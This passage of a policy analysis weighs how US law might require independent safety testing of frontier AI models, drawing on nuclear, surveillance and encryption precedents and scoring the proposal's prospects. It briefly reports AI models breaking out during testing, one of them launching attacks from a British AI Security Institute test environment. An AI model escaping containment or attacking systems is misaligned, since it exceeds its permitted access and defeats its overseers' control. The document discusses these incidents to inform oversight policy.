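The annual defence bill has carried several of the changes in these cases, including the 1998 satellite rule and the law that undid it. The defence act for fiscal 2026 included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, while broader bills on children's safety online ran into disputes over preemption and enforcement, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Senator Adam Schiff timed a bill to limit AI in lethal strikes and domestic surveillance for the next defence bill, according to his office's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026).

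That route suits military uses of AI better than general rules for developers, which other committees handle. Party leaders can also remove an attached provision in private, as negotiators did with the GAIN AI Act in 2025.

An expiry date helps the side that would accept the law lapsing. Expiry dates helped critics of Section 702, who wanted to change an existing power. Safety advocates want to create a new power, so an expiry date on a testing law would help their opponents. New START shows the risk of an expiry date, because the treaty ended while one side was still offering to keep its limits.

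An expiration date would be more useful to advocates in federal preemption. If federal law overrode state laws for only three years, the companies would need 60 Senate votes to extend it, and safety groups could demand stronger rules in return. The companies would bargain too. Supporters of Section 702 used its 2024 renewal to widen the law, so safety groups would have to expect attempts to weaken the testing rules when preemption came up for renewal.

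### Build institutions that outlast the moment

After the veto, California's governor asked Bommasani and colleagues for advice. They argue that early choices are hard to undo, pointing to decisions about the internet's design that still shape it. They recommend independent checks on companies' safety claims, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting incidents. California passed a transparency law, SB 53, in 2025. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that the state's choices in carrying it out will affect AI policy well beyond California.

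Missile defence is the clearest case for this advice, because the programme had an agency and contractors to defend it, while the treaty that limited it had neither.

An institution can also survive but change its purpose. The surveillance court that Congress created to protect Americans later approved the bulk collection of their phone records. The White House has already asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to one of its own offices.

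Leicht wants to put much of the testing outside the government for this reason. He argues that a large market of independent evaluators would know more than the intelligence agencies, making it harder to justify moving all the work into secret. Evaluators would also have contracts to defend, and similar interests have protected other reforms. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that government testers might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing, because there are only about five frontier developers. With so few possible customers, a private tester would have a strong reason to please each one, unless a regulator chose or paid the testers.

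### Where the comparison with earlier cases is weak

In the nuclear cases, Washington owned the weapons. Congress could stop a missile defence by refusing to fund it, but it can't stop a privately financed AI model that way. A study of early nuclear policy excerpted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* lists this among several differences from AI. It also notes that a test explosion is easier to verify than work on AI, and that the risk of an AI accident is harder to picture. Encryption is more like AI in that private firms made it, and the government eventually gave up most of its controls on it. But encryption software could spread almost anywhere, whereas frontier AI needs large data centres and advanced chips, which is why Leicht thinks a government could keep control of it.

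Another difference is that AI models change quickly. The argument about decoys stayed true for years because the missile defence hardly changed. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and by July members of Congress were writing about its successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The quickest major reform in the surveillance cases came 24 months after the disclosures that prompted it. Expert testimony about a particular model might be out of date before a committee finished its hearings.

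Everyone who debated nuclear weapons after 1945 knew what had happened to Hiroshima, but no AI accident has done comparable harm. The best precedent for AI is therefore the Nunn-Lugar law, which dealt with a danger that had not yet materialised. Even a vivid danger may not hold people's attention for long. After the war many Americans took seriously a plan to put atomic energy under international control, but the study excerpted by BlueDot Impact calls such support "tenuous and fleeting".

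Some AI developers also ask for rules, which missile contractors and satellite makers never did. The nearest parallel is the 1978 wiretap law, which officials supported because it gave them legal security. It imposed a real limit but left the agencies a great deal of freedom. Anthropic's leaked draft bill raised the same concern. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Hashim feared that passing it would use up the chance to pass a stronger one. Anthropic has promised to rewrite part of the bill.

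### Compulsory outside testing as a worked example

Suppose a bill's main rule required independent testers to examine a frontier model before its release and let the government block the release if they found a severe danger. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act both contain versions of this rule. The table shows how the proposal scores, as of December 2026, on the conditions that helped change policy in the earlier cases.

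| Mechanism | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Focusing event | Partial | The hacking incidents discredited the belief that companies can contain their models, but most people felt no harm |
| Confirmed disclosure | Strong | The companies admitted the incidents, so nobody can dismiss them as rumours |
| Proposal ready | Strong | Three bills with a similar structure exist, though the SAFE AI Act is still a draft |
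| Expert agreement | Partial | Many experts want outside checks, but they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is |
| Cross-party coalition | Partial | The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and preemption divides the proposal's natural allies |
| Hawkish endorser | Partial | The Senate's Republican leader is negotiating a narrower bill |
| Public pressure | Partial | Polls show wide support, but no mass movement is demanding this rule |
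| Support from the administration | Weak | It favours voluntary reviews and company-hired auditors, and resists binding rules |
| Deadline or must-pass bill | Weak | No existing safety law expires if Congress does nothing |
| Lock-in after passage | Partial | Testers would defend the system, but a hostile president could leave it short of staff |

The conditions don't matter equally, so adding up the scores would be misleading. Baumgartner and colleagues found that existing policies usually survive unless the administration is pushing for change, so the Trump administration's resistance outweighs several of the better scores. The bill will probably not become law in 2027 unless Trump changes his mind or a much worse incident occurs.

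The Democratic takeover will help it get a hearing. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and in line to chair it, wants a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Polls also show public support. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites one in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, and the office of Rep. Ted Lieu cites another in which 86 percent supported requiring a way to shut AI systems down. Leicht's warning still applies, because people who support these measures in a poll may not care enough to vote on the issue.

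Opponents also have a good argument that a rule applying only before release would not have prevented the incidents, because the models broke out during testing. One of them launched attacks from a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, and careless outside testing could cause more such incidents. The SAFE AI Act partly addresses this objection by covering models before companies use them internally.

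The rule would also depend on the capacity of the agency carrying it out. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about the Commerce Department's testing centre, which would need enough people and tools to keep up with every release. Suppose five companies each release four models a year and a review takes 90 days. That makes 20 reviews a year, with about five under way at any time. If each needs 15 testers, the centre must have 75 working on reviews full-time. With 30, it would have to do less thorough reviews or keep companies waiting. Delays would give the companies a fair complaint and the White House an easy reason to waive the rule.

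A deal might still be possible if Congress let federal law override state laws only once the testers were in place, and then only for three years. That would meet two of Americans for Responsible Innovation's objections to the FRONTIER Act and create the deadline that the proposal lacks. The companies would have a reason to help build the testing system, since they would get nothing until it worked. If Leicht is right about the coalition, most of the unions and child safety groups would still refuse.
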